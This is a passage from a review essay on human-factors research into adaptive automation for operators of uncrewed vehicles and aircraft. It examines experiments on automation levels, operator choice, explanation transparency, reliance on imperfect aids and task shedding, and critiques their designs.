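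The other four missions can't explain the difference. If participants had noticed every jump in the second halves of those missions, and had otherwise done no better than in the fixed condition, the triggered average would have been about 3.6 percentage points higher than the fixed one, but the actual gap was 14.9 points. Parasuraman and colleagues got the same statistical results when they excluded the participants who had not received the aid.

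Participants' beliefs may have made the difference. They knew that the software might come on, but Parasuraman and colleagues do not say whether participants knew which rule applied in each mission. If they did, they could also infer from the message in a triggered mission that they had been missing changes on the map, and they may have started watching it more closely. A fixed system could give the same feedback by reporting how many changes the operator had missed.

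Differences between the missions, or in the order in which people did them, could also explain these results. If the triggered missions were slightly easier, participants would have noticed more jumps, answered the radio faster and reported less workload, as they did. Chance could have contributed too, but it is less likely to explain several differences at once.

The trigger was also a crude measure of who needed help, because it was based on only four jumps. Someone who normally notices 30% of jumps would still reach the 50% threshold about 35% of the time by chance.

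### Moving the level up and down

The aid in Robotic NCO came on at most once per mission and then stayed on. Gloria Calhoun and others used the ALOA simulation to study automation whose level could rise and fall repeatedly. In their 2011 experiment, the system tracked how well each participant performed five types of task and adjusted the level of the image-analysis aid accordingly. Ruff and Calhoun report that participants did better on the images, and on other tasks, when the level changed than when it stayed fixed, and that participants preferred the changing version.

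However, the system raised the automation level more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that the aid improved performance at high levels, which made it harder to meet the requirement for lowering the level again. Good performance was supposed to lower the level, but participants may have had to do better than expected for their current level, and people who already have a lot of help have less room to improve.

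A later experiment by Crystal Miller suggests another reason. Participants took slightly longer over images at the highest level of automation (12.5 seconds) than at the lowest (12.0 seconds). Many seemed to work out the answer themselves at every level and then compare it with the software's, checking again if the two differed. A system that measures performance by speed could misclassify this checking as overload and keep the level high.

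Either way, the first scheme left operators at the levels where complacency is most likely. In the 2012 experiment, Calhoun and her co-authors corrected this by making it easier to trigger a decrease than an increase. Miller's version of the rule, modelled on this work, has three steps:

1. When the participant finishes a task, the system compares her time with an expected range, such as 10 to 13 seconds for an image.
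2. It adds one to a running tally if she was slower than the range and subtracts one if she was faster. A time within the range leaves the tally unchanged.
3. The tally starts at 2. If it reaches 5, the aid goes up one level, and if it reaches 0, the aid goes down one level. The tally then returns to 2.

An increase in automation therefore takes a net three slow responses, and a decrease takes two fast ones. If an operator is equally likely to be too slow or too fast on each task, the tally will reach 0 before 5 in 60% of cases, so she will gradually drift towards low automation. If both limits were equally far from the starting point, increases and decreases would be equally likely.

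With the new thresholds, participants spent more time at low levels of automation and still analysed images faster and more accurately than at a fixed level. This is better evidence than the first experiment, where extra automation could have produced the advantage. But Ruff and Calhoun do not say which level the fixed condition used, so the amount of automation could still explain part of the difference.

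Participants could also influence the automation level indirectly. One person in the 2012 experiment reported hurrying through the aircraft health checks because they were easier than the images. Her fast times kept the aid at a low level, as if she were coping well, while her other tasks suffered. An operator who understands the rule can use it to influence the level, so a system-triggered condition may give some people a degree of choice.

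### Changes by the clock

Calhoun's participants might have done better simply because the level changed, whatever the reason. A change could break the monotony or draw attention back to the images. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this with 24 people in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*. The level changed according to performance for one group and according to elapsed time for the other, with the rate of the timed changes taken from an earlier performance-based experiment.

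The two groups did not differ significantly in performance. If changing the automation level at arbitrary times does not make people do worse, the earlier advantage may have had little to do with giving them help when they needed it. The operator's own choice would also seem less important, since changes that nobody chose and that were unrelated to the operator's performance seemed to work just as well.

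That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. With 12 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large, and it could easily have missed a smaller one. It also had no group whose automation level stayed fixed, so it can't show that changing the level at set times is better than never changing it. And the level changed significantly more often in the performance-based group, so the groups differed in how often the level changed as well as in what triggered the changes.

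Crystal Miller's 2013 thesis gives some indication of whether the number of changes matters. She tested 32 people, half of them with the rule described above. For the others, she weighted each type of task by its importance to the mission and how rarely it occurred:

weight = 2 × priority ÷ number of tasks per mission

She then dropped any fraction. Responding to red aeroplanes had a priority of 45 and came up 17 times, so its weight was 5. Analysing images had a priority of 15 and came up 30 times, so its weight was 1. The tally in this version started at 4, with limits at 0 and 8. One slow response to a red aeroplane could therefore raise the level of the image aid, while it took four slow image analyses to do the same.

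The weighted rule produced nearly twice as many changes of automation level, averaging 7.8 per 15-minute mission instead of 4.2. But participants were not significantly better at analysing images or at responding to red aeroplanes, a change-detection task. They responded correctly to 87.5% of the aeroplanes, compared with 85.7% under the unweighted rule. If every change made operators more alert, the difference should have been larger. Participants with the weighted rule also tended to spend less time at the highest level, which could have offset some of the benefit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of changes. Miller suggests adding a scheme whose triggers conflict with the task priorities. If people did just as well with it, the changes themselves would probably be responsible for the benefit.

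### Help at the right time

Changing the automation level at set times may have worked in ALOA because tasks arrived at a fairly steady rate. Timing should matter more if the workload varies. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes a 1997 study by Brian Hilburn and others in which military air traffic controllers used software that calculated descent paths for aircraft. The software was available either all the time, only in heavy traffic, or only in light traffic. Pupil size and heart rate indicated that controllers had the lowest workload when it was available only in heavy traffic.

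In the comparison with light traffic, the aid was switched on and off under both arrangements, so the switching alone can't explain why one was better. But this result concerns workload, not error detection.

Ewart de Visser and Parasuraman tested similar timing with air and ground vehicles in 2011, using target-recognition software that made mistakes. In their first experiment, they varied the software's reliability, and people working with it did better overall than people or software alone. In the second, people worked without the software, with it always on, or with it coming on when the task load was high. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, reports that the last arrangement produced the lowest workload and the greatest trust.

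If people trusted the imperfect software more because it stayed off when they didn't need it, they might use it more sensibly, but they might also check it less. Johnson gives no results on whether they noticed more of its mistakes when task load triggered it. Since the software was on for less of the mission then, an experimenter would also have to compare error detection during the periods when it was on in both conditions.

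### Pilots who can refuse

A US Army experiment reported in November 2025 comes closer to isolating the effect of the operator's choice, because the automation could change in every condition. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators simultaneously responded to warning lights, tuned radios, kept a moving circle on a target and managed fuel. The task resembled cockpit work and involved no uncrewed vehicles.

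Software estimated each pilot's workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate became too high, the software selected a task to automate, and when the estimate became too low, it selected one to return to the pilot. In the "forced" condition, the software made the change itself. In the "voluntary" condition, it coloured a switch to suggest the change, and the pilot decided whether to make it. Each pilot did two ten-minute sessions in each condition, one with a panel explaining the workload estimate and one without.

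The experimenters measured awareness with SAGAT. Averaged over the two versions of the display, pilots scored as follows:

| | Forced | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 64% | 56% |
| Comprehension | 64% | 84% |
| Anticipation | 47% | 45% |

Pilots who controlled the changes seemed to comprehend more but perceive less. The difference in comprehension is large and highly significant, while the difference in perception is smaller but also significant. There is no clear difference in anticipation. Vogl and colleagues emphasise the gain in comprehension and recommend voluntary changes.

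However, one example of a comprehension question asks which tasks were automated during the previous round. A pilot who operated the switches would be more likely to know the answer, even if she paid no more attention to the tasks themselves. The question therefore mainly measures mode awareness. Without separate results for each question, the gain doesn't show that pilots better understood what was happening in the simulated aircraft.

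In the voluntary condition, eye tracking showed that about 13% of the time pilots spent looking at the fuel task came while it was automated, compared with 26% in the forced condition. Vogl and colleagues interpret the lower figure as healthy trust. But the automation achieved only about 80% of the possible score, and they report no measure of whether pilots noticed its mistakes. Pilots who had handed over the task themselves may have been too ready to stop watching it, as sceptics of delegation would predict. The difference could also partly reflect how long the task stayed automated in each condition.

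The pilots' choices could also have affected which tasks the software performed and when, so the two conditions may have differed in more than whether pilots had a choice. Vogl and colleagues conclude that hiding the explanatory panel helped pilots anticipate events, but their averages show better anticipation when it was visible (63%, compared with about 29% when it was hidden).

### A combined estimate

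Johnson combined 35 studies from many kinds of work and found moderate benefits from changing the level of automation. Task performance improved by 0.35 standard deviations and workload fell by 0.5. Scores improved by 0.3 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55) in a category that includes situation awareness, responding to critical events and recovering from failures. An average person in the adaptive conditions would do better in this category than about 62% of people in the comparison conditions.

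These figures can't show whether choice matters, because Johnson counted changes made by the user and changes made by the system as the same kind of automation. She also combined studies that compared flexible automation with fixed automation and studies that compared it with manual control, so some of the benefit could come from having automation at all.

In Johnson's comparison of triggers, systems that responded to the operator's state produced the largest benefits, followed by those that responded to events. Systems that responded to poor performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits. Johnson also describes experiments by Jürgen Sauer and others in which performance-based changes sometimes left people more tired and anxious than event-based changes or changes they made themselves. Some may have worried about losing control whenever they made a mistake. If so, the choice would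 matter partly because it spares operators the unpleasantness of having their performance monitored in this way.

### Can an operator predict a system that adjusts itself?

In 1994, Charles Billings and David Woods, who studied automation in aviation, warned that a system that changes its own behaviour may be hard to predict. In the convoy mission, software meant to protect the operator's awareness might take over the video search whenever she starts missing cars and hand it back when she recovers. If she didn't notice the handback, she would think the software was still searching the street when nobody was, and her awareness would suffer.

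Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo reply that several simulation studies found better awareness with such systems, but they acknowledge it is unclear whether this would hold in practice. Their own Robotic NCO results only weakly answer the objection, because the software came on at most once per mission, always at the halfway point, and a message announced it. Participants therefore had little to predict, and they never had to take the task back.

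The ALOA experiments are a harder test because the level changed several times in both directions. People whose level changed by the clock, regardless of their work, did not do significantly worse, as they should have if unpredictable changes did serious harm. However, the experiment was too small to rule out such harm.

Crystal Miller asked her participants how often the automation surprised them. Their average answers fell between "seldom" and "occasionally". Participants with the weighted rule reported less surprise, even though that rule changed the level more often. Perhaps a change surprises people less if it follows a mistake they know is important. But this was the only significant difference among 11 questions about each mission. If the rules were equally surprising and the questions independent, at least one question would show a difference this strong about one time in five.

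Designers can also make changes easier to follow. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) recommends clear signals about when and why control is shifting, with ample warning before a person has to take over. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that early systems should change the automation level only with the operator's permission, or after giving notice so the operator can stop the change. They would allow changes without permission for specific safety responses. But a warning is another message to read, and a busy operator may approve a request without thinking.

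Another solution is to let the operator write the rules before the mission. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for Army helicopter pilots that passed tests in simulators and in flight. An operator could specify that the software should take over the video search whenever enemy forces appear. She would know what to expect without having to decide under fire, though she might forget the rule or meet a situation she had not foreseen.

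If warnings and advance rules solve the problem, they weaken the case for letting operators set the level during the mission. An operator who changes a setting knows that it is about to change. This knowledge may be what keeps her aware, and a system could provide it by telling her about the change in advance.

### Giving one operator another's changes

A yoked experiment could separate these explanations. One operator, the leader, sets the level of automation as she likes, and the experimenter records every change. A partner then does the same mission, with the same vehicles, events and software errors, while the system changes the level exactly as the leader did. Both operators have the same levels of automation at the same times, but only the leader chooses them.

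Ruff and colleagues recommended following their clock-based experiment with a yoked one, in which a leader's performance would trigger changes in automation level for both the leader and a partner. This comparison would show whether it helps to base the changes on a person's own performance. To test the effect of choice, the leader would have to set the level herself. Kidwell's experiment, in which participants noticed slightly more changes when they controlled the automation level, had no yoked partners.

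Some partners could also get a warning before each change, to separate the benefit of knowing about a change from the benefit of choosing it. A further group would work without any changes. Suppose, for example, that the groups caught these proportions of the automation's errors:

| Group | Errors caught | Gain over the row above | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes of level | 50% | – | – |
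| Leader's changes, without warning | 54% | 4 points | Changing the level |
| Leader's changes, with warning | 58% | 4 points | Knowing that a change is coming |
| Leaders | 60% | 2 points | Choosing the change |

If an experiment included only the first and last groups, researchers would find a ten-point advantage and could easily attribute all of it to choice, although choice accounts for only two points.

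The first row needs care, because a group fixed at a single level would usually have more or less automation than the leaders. A better baseline combines several fixed groups in proportion to the leaders' use of each level. If the leaders meet 40% of the errors at the veto level and 60% at the consent level, the baseline is:

0.4 × (proportion caught by people fixed at veto) + 0.6 × (proportion caught by people fixed at consent)

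If the first group catches 35% of errors and the second catches 60%, the baseline is 50%. Any difference between the baseline and the partners' result would then come from the changes in automation level or their timing, not from the overall amount of automation.

A weakness of yoking is that the help is timed to suit the leaders. A leader can ask for more help when she is struggling, but her partner gets it at the same moment whether he needs it or not. This matters little if both are busy because five images have just arrived. But if the leader raised the level because she had lost track of a robot, her partner may be coping well when the change comes. The leaders could therefore catch more errors because of this timing, even if choosing had no effect on their alertness.

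An experimenter could reduce this problem by having each operator set the automation level in one mission, then imposing the same changes on her in a second mission with a similar pattern of events. Other operators would choose the level in both missions, to show how much people improve with practice alone. The changes still wouldn't match each operator's needs perfectly, because she won't struggle at exactly the same moments twice, but they would at least suit her way of working.

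## Do supervisors who can adjust an aid accept fewer of its mistakes?

Few experiments on setting the level of automation have counted how many of the automation's mistakes operators caught. Experiments on automated advice do count them, because operators accept or reject each recommendation and the experimenter knows which ones are wrong. In a few of these experiments, operators can also adjust the aid, but they change how much of its reasoning it displays, not how much of the task it does.

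### Two ways to use advice badly

An operator can accept wrong advice or reject right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the terms over-reliance and under-reliance for these errors, while human-factors researchers often call them misuse and disuse. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, which concerns people searching for undersea threats, expresses both as percentages:

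Misuse = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ wrong recommendations seen

Disuse = 100% − (right recommendations accepted ÷ right recommendations seen)

The share of an aid's mistakes that operators accept means little without the share of its correct recommendations that they reject, and vice versa. Suppose an aid chooses between two vehicles and is right 80% of the time. An operator who accepts every recommendation will pick the right vehicle 80% of the time. So will an operator who catches every mistake but also rejects a quarter of the correct recommendations. An experimenter who looked only at accepted mistakes would think the second operator far better. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that anyone who tests how well people catch AI errors must also test whether they leave correct output alone.

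As in Wohleber's experiment, people may agree with an aid because they reached the same answer themselves. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) deals with this by recording drone operators' decisions before and after they use the aid's display. If an operator drops a correct answer in favour of the aid's wrong one, the aid has misled her. Most experiments on vehicle supervision record only the final decision, so they measure how well the person and the aid do together.

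### Choosing between two vehicles

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and others, mostly at the University of Western Australia, have used much the same task in a series of experiments. On each mission, the participant chooses between two uncrewed vehicles. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores are better. The mission gives each score a weight. Symbols on a map mark conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's scores if they lie on its path.

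Suppose travel time has 80% of the weight. The first vehicle has a time score of 20 and the second has 24, but rain on the first vehicle's path raises its score to 26. The second vehicle is then the better choice. If the aid overlooks the rain, it will recommend the first.

The experimenters vary how much explanation the aid gives. With the brief explanation, the participant sees how heavily the aid weighted each score. With the full explanation, she also sees which vehicle it rates higher on each score, and a bar graph of its calculations. In this example, the graph would show a time score of 20 for the first vehicle, with no rain symbol above the bar, and she could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map. With the brief explanation, she could still work out the right answer from the map, but she couldn't see where the aid had made its mistake.

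On some missions the aid miscalculates slightly but still recommends the right vehicle, so participants who reject every recommendation with a faulty graph will reject some correct ones.

Participants in the standard version have no other task to attend to, so these experiments mostly test how people use advice when they have time to consider it.

### What a fixed explanation achieves

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the 131 students worked with the brief explanation for half of their 200 missions and the full explanation for the other half. With the full explanation, they accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. They did not reject more of the wrong advice, but their sensitivity (d′) still rose because they accepted more right advice without accepting more wrong advice. People can therefore score as using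 an aid more accurately while accepting just as many of its mistakes.

About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the experimenters had told them meant 90% or 60% sure. Seeing the aid's confidence made no difference overall. When the aid was highly confident, students accepted more of both its right and wrong advice, and when it was somewhat confident, they rejected more of both.

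Tatasciore and colleagues later pooled six experiments with the vehicle task. The full explanation led people to accept more right advice, decide faster and trust the aid more. It also made them more willing to agree with the aid in general, and did not reliably help them reject wrong advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 study by Bansal and others with a similar result. In that study, explanations led people to accept more recommendations, whether right or wrong, and did not make decisions more accurate than showing the AI's answer and its confidence.

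A graph that reveals the aid's mistakes doesn't help people catch them, possibly because they check the aid's advice less when they have the graph. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) let participants verify the aid's advice with a calculator for a financial penalty. Participants who got more explanation verified the advice less often, and their decisions were no more accurate.

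Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit. They may be right, since the display could have saved participants from doing the sums. But an operator who reads the explanation instead of checking the map is relying on the same calculation that produced the advice. If the aid's calculation omits the rain, the graph will too, and she'll notice the omission only if she looks for the rain.

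Higher stakes did more to help people catch mistakes. When a wrong decision would cost them more money, participants in the same experiment checked more of the advice and rejected more of the wrong advice. They also reported a higher workload.

Doubts about the aid can have a similar effect. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an earlier experiment by Isabella Gegoff and others, who told participants before each set of missions how reliable the aid would be. The full explanation helped participants reject wrong advice when they expected a less reliable aid, but not when they expected a more reliable one, perhaps because they then saw little reason to study the graph.

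The IMPACT experiments, in which one person directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, used a much less reliable aid. In a 2016 study by Mercado and others, the aid offered a recommended plan and a backup for each mission. In three of every eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intent made the backup the better plan. Participants used the recommendations more accurately when the aid explained more, without taking longer or reporting more workload. Stowers and others reported similar benefits in 2020.

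The aid was wrong so often that people had good reason to read the explanations. Armed forces would probably want a much more accurate aid before using it on real missions, and Gegoff's earlier result suggests that the explanations would then do less to help operators catch its mistakes.

Designers could also leave out the recommendation and show only the information, hoping that operators will think harder. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Each did 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without. They chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. The students were slightly more accurate unaided than the aid was alone, and more accurate still with it, as de Visser and Parasuraman's participants were.

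About two-thirds of the students also saw extra information about the system's calculations and had to judge after every mission whether it was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that people examine information more closely when they aren't told what to choose. Rovira's battlefield experiment also supports this interpretation, because wrong recommendations did far more harm than wrong information. However, the difference in Gegoff's study is only one percentage point, and having to answer the question every time may have kept the students checking when they would otherwise have stopped.

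The extra information improved the students' choices only when it came with a recommendation. Removing the recommendations to make the students think harder would therefore have made their decisions worse.

### Letting operators ask for the explanation

If people neglect an explanation that is always on the screen, they might pay more attention to one they have asked for. Tatasciore and colleagues reasoned that someone who asks for information expects it to be useful, and so should study it more thoroughly. This is close to the argument for delegation, which is that choosing prompts the operator to think.

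Each of the two experiments had 50 missions with the brief explanation, 50 with the full one, and 50 in which the student chose between them. The aid was right 80% of the time, and students knew it was highly reliable but not perfect.

In the first experiment, students looked at each mission for six seconds without seeing the vehicles' scores or the aid's advice. They rated its difficulty and then, when they had a choice, picked an explanation. They tended to ask for the full explanation when a mission looked hard, rating those missions 5.5 on average on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.9 for the others. They didn't ask for it significantly more often on high-risk missions, although mistakes on those missions cost them more of their bonus.

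The first experiment did not reproduce the usual finding that the full explanation improves sensitivity, so Tatasciore and her colleagues made the second more like their earlier work. They put the brief and full explanations in separate sets of missions instead of mixing them, and removed the six-second preview and the risk levels. In the missions where students could choose between explanations, they began with the brief one and could click for the full one at any time.

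| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose the full explanation | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |
| Right advice accepted with a choice | More than with brief; no clear difference from full | More than with brief; no clear difference from full |
| Wrong advice rejected | No clear difference | No clear difference |
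| Decision time with a choice | No clear difference from either fixed setting | No clear difference from either fixed setting |
| Workload | Higher with a choice than with fixed settings | No clear difference |
| Trust | No clear difference | Higher with a choice than with brief |

Across the two experiments, students chose the full explanation on 41% of missions. Having the choice did not improve their overall ability to tell right advice from wrong, compared with either fixed setting.

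In the first experiment, students accepted 88% of the right advice with the brief explanation, 92% with the full one and 91% when they could choose. These averages and the students' average bias towards agreeing suggest that they rejected roughly 72%, 67% and 69% of the wrong advice, though these are estimates and the differences between them could be chance. The estimates imply that students chose the right vehicle on about 85% to 87% of missions in all three conditions, so their own judgement improved on an aid that was right 80% of the time.

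Having to make the choice could have caused the extra workload in the first experiment. However, students gave a single workload rating for all the fixed missions, which included both kinds of explanation. In the second experiment, students rated workload after every mission, and having a choice no longer made a significant difference. Choosing therefore probably added little workload in this task.

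### Did asking make people look harder?

If asking for the explanation had no effect of its own, students with a choice should have done as well as a mixture of the two fixed conditions. In the first experiment, they saw the full explanation on 39% of missions and the brief one on 61%. The expected acceptance of right advice is therefore:

0.39 × 92% + 0.61 × 88% = 89.6%

The actual figure was 91%. By the same calculation, using the rough estimates, students would be expected to reject about 70% of the wrong advice, and they seem to have rejected about 69%. The students did almost exactly as expected if they had received the same number of full explanations at random. The small gain on right advice could be chance, or it could be because students asked for help where they needed it most.

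The experiments could still have missed a small benefit. Each student met only ten wrong recommendations in each condition, which is few for measuring how well someone catches mistakes. In the second experiment, 33 of the 88 students either always or never used the full explanation, so any effect of asking for it would have had to come from the other 55. But Tatasciore and her colleagues had enough students for a 95% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of 0.43 standard deviations, about the size they had found between brief and full explanations in earlier work. Choosing is therefore unlikely to have a benefit that large.

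The missions for which students requested the full explanation were probably harder, so the researchers could not tell whether students did better on them. Comparing each student with a yoked partner, who sees the full explanation on the same missions without requesting it, would solve this problem.

Tatasciore and colleagues know of only one earlier study of this kind, by Vered and others in 2020, which also used uncrewed vehicles. Some participants could request information when they wanted it, while others had to step through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could choose requested it on 68% of trials. They decided faster and trusted the aid more than the others did, but judged its advice about as accurately.

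These results count against the idea that choosing makes people think harder, because the conditions favoured such an effect. The students chose seconds before deciding, the choice concerned the same mission, and they had no other tasks. For a supervisor who delegates a video search, any benefit from choosing would have much longer to fade.

However, choosing an explanation is different from choosing a level of automation. Whatever the students chose, the aid recommended one vehicle and waited for them to decide. An operator who sets the level of automation chooses whether she or the automation makes the decision, and at the veto level she may never look at the recommendation. She also has to consider what the automation is likely to get wrong, whereas the students only had to notice that a mission looked hard. Setting the level could therefore affect an operator more than asking for an explanation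 does, for better or worse.

In a study by Vogl and colleagues, Army aviators had a higher workload when a panel explained the automation's state and reasoning, perhaps because they were doing four tasks at once. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding such panels until pilots call them up. Tatasciore's experiments suggest that on-demand explanations need not make people accept more bad advice. But the students in those experiments left the full explanation hidden on most missions, even though it appeared without delay and hardly cluttered the screen. Busy pilots may open such a panel even less often.

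Designers can also explain an aid before the mission starts. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports experiments with an aid that recommends how a ship should avoid collisions. People were better at deciding when to comply with the aid if they had learnt beforehand which variables it considered. Adding a measure of confidence to each recommendation did not help further. An advance explanation takes no attention during the mission and gives the operator the kind of knowledge Miller expects a good delegator to have about what her subordinate can and cannot do.

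### Handing over the whole task

Some aids let the operator stop judging recommendations and hand over the task completely, which researchers call task shedding. Shedding a task is a choice of automation level, and a sensible operator should make it more readily when the aid is good. Lehman (2019), in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, tested whether people do.

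Lehman analysed the results of 61 students who did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on a target while searching pictures of terrain for tanks, with 15 seconds for each picture. An aid recommended "tank present" or "tank absent", with varying amounts of explanation. Students could answer themselves or press a button to delegate. If they delegated, the aid answered that picture and the rest of the set of five, and they got the task back when the next set began.

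Before they started, half the students learnt that the aid had been right 60% of the time, and the other half that it had been right 90%. Those with the better aid trusted it much more, with an average rating of 9.5 out of 12 compared with 6.9, but they did not delegate significantly more often or sooner. The amount of explanation made no clear difference either. Only 26 of the 61 students ever delegated.

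Keeping the task was reasonable for students with the 60% aid, which was only slightly better than guessing (right about half the time). Students with the 90% aid probably lost some accuracy by keeping it, since the two groups together got about 79% of the pictures right. Delegating would also have let students concentrate on the joystick. Lehman sees this as a bias towards keeping control, and reports that students kept it even though they ran out of time on some pictures as a result.

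The design gave them little reason to delegate, though. The recommendation was already on the screen, so a student could agree with it on one picture and disagree on the next, but delegating removed that choice for the rest of the set. Thropp's students, who could take a task back at any time, used their highest level of automation much more. People may delegate more if they can easily change their minds.

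Trust among Lehman's students had a correlation of about 0.60 with whether they agreed with the aid, but only 0.14 with whether they delegated. A trust questionnaire may therefore help designers predict how operators will treat advice, but not who will hand over the task.

Experience with an aid may influence people more than a reliability figure they have read. Lehman describes a 2013 study by Bliss and others in which people were more likely to hand over a task to automation that had proved reliable. But many of those who handed it over did so immediately, which suggests they had decided before the trial began. An operator who decides in advance isn't assessing the vehicles and the situation as she delegates, and that assessment was supposed to keep her alert.

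Lehman also cites a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who observed that operators tend to leave control where it is, whether they or the automation have it. Operators who choose when to switch may therefore seldom get the spells of manual work that helped the volunteers in the 1996 cockpit experiment.
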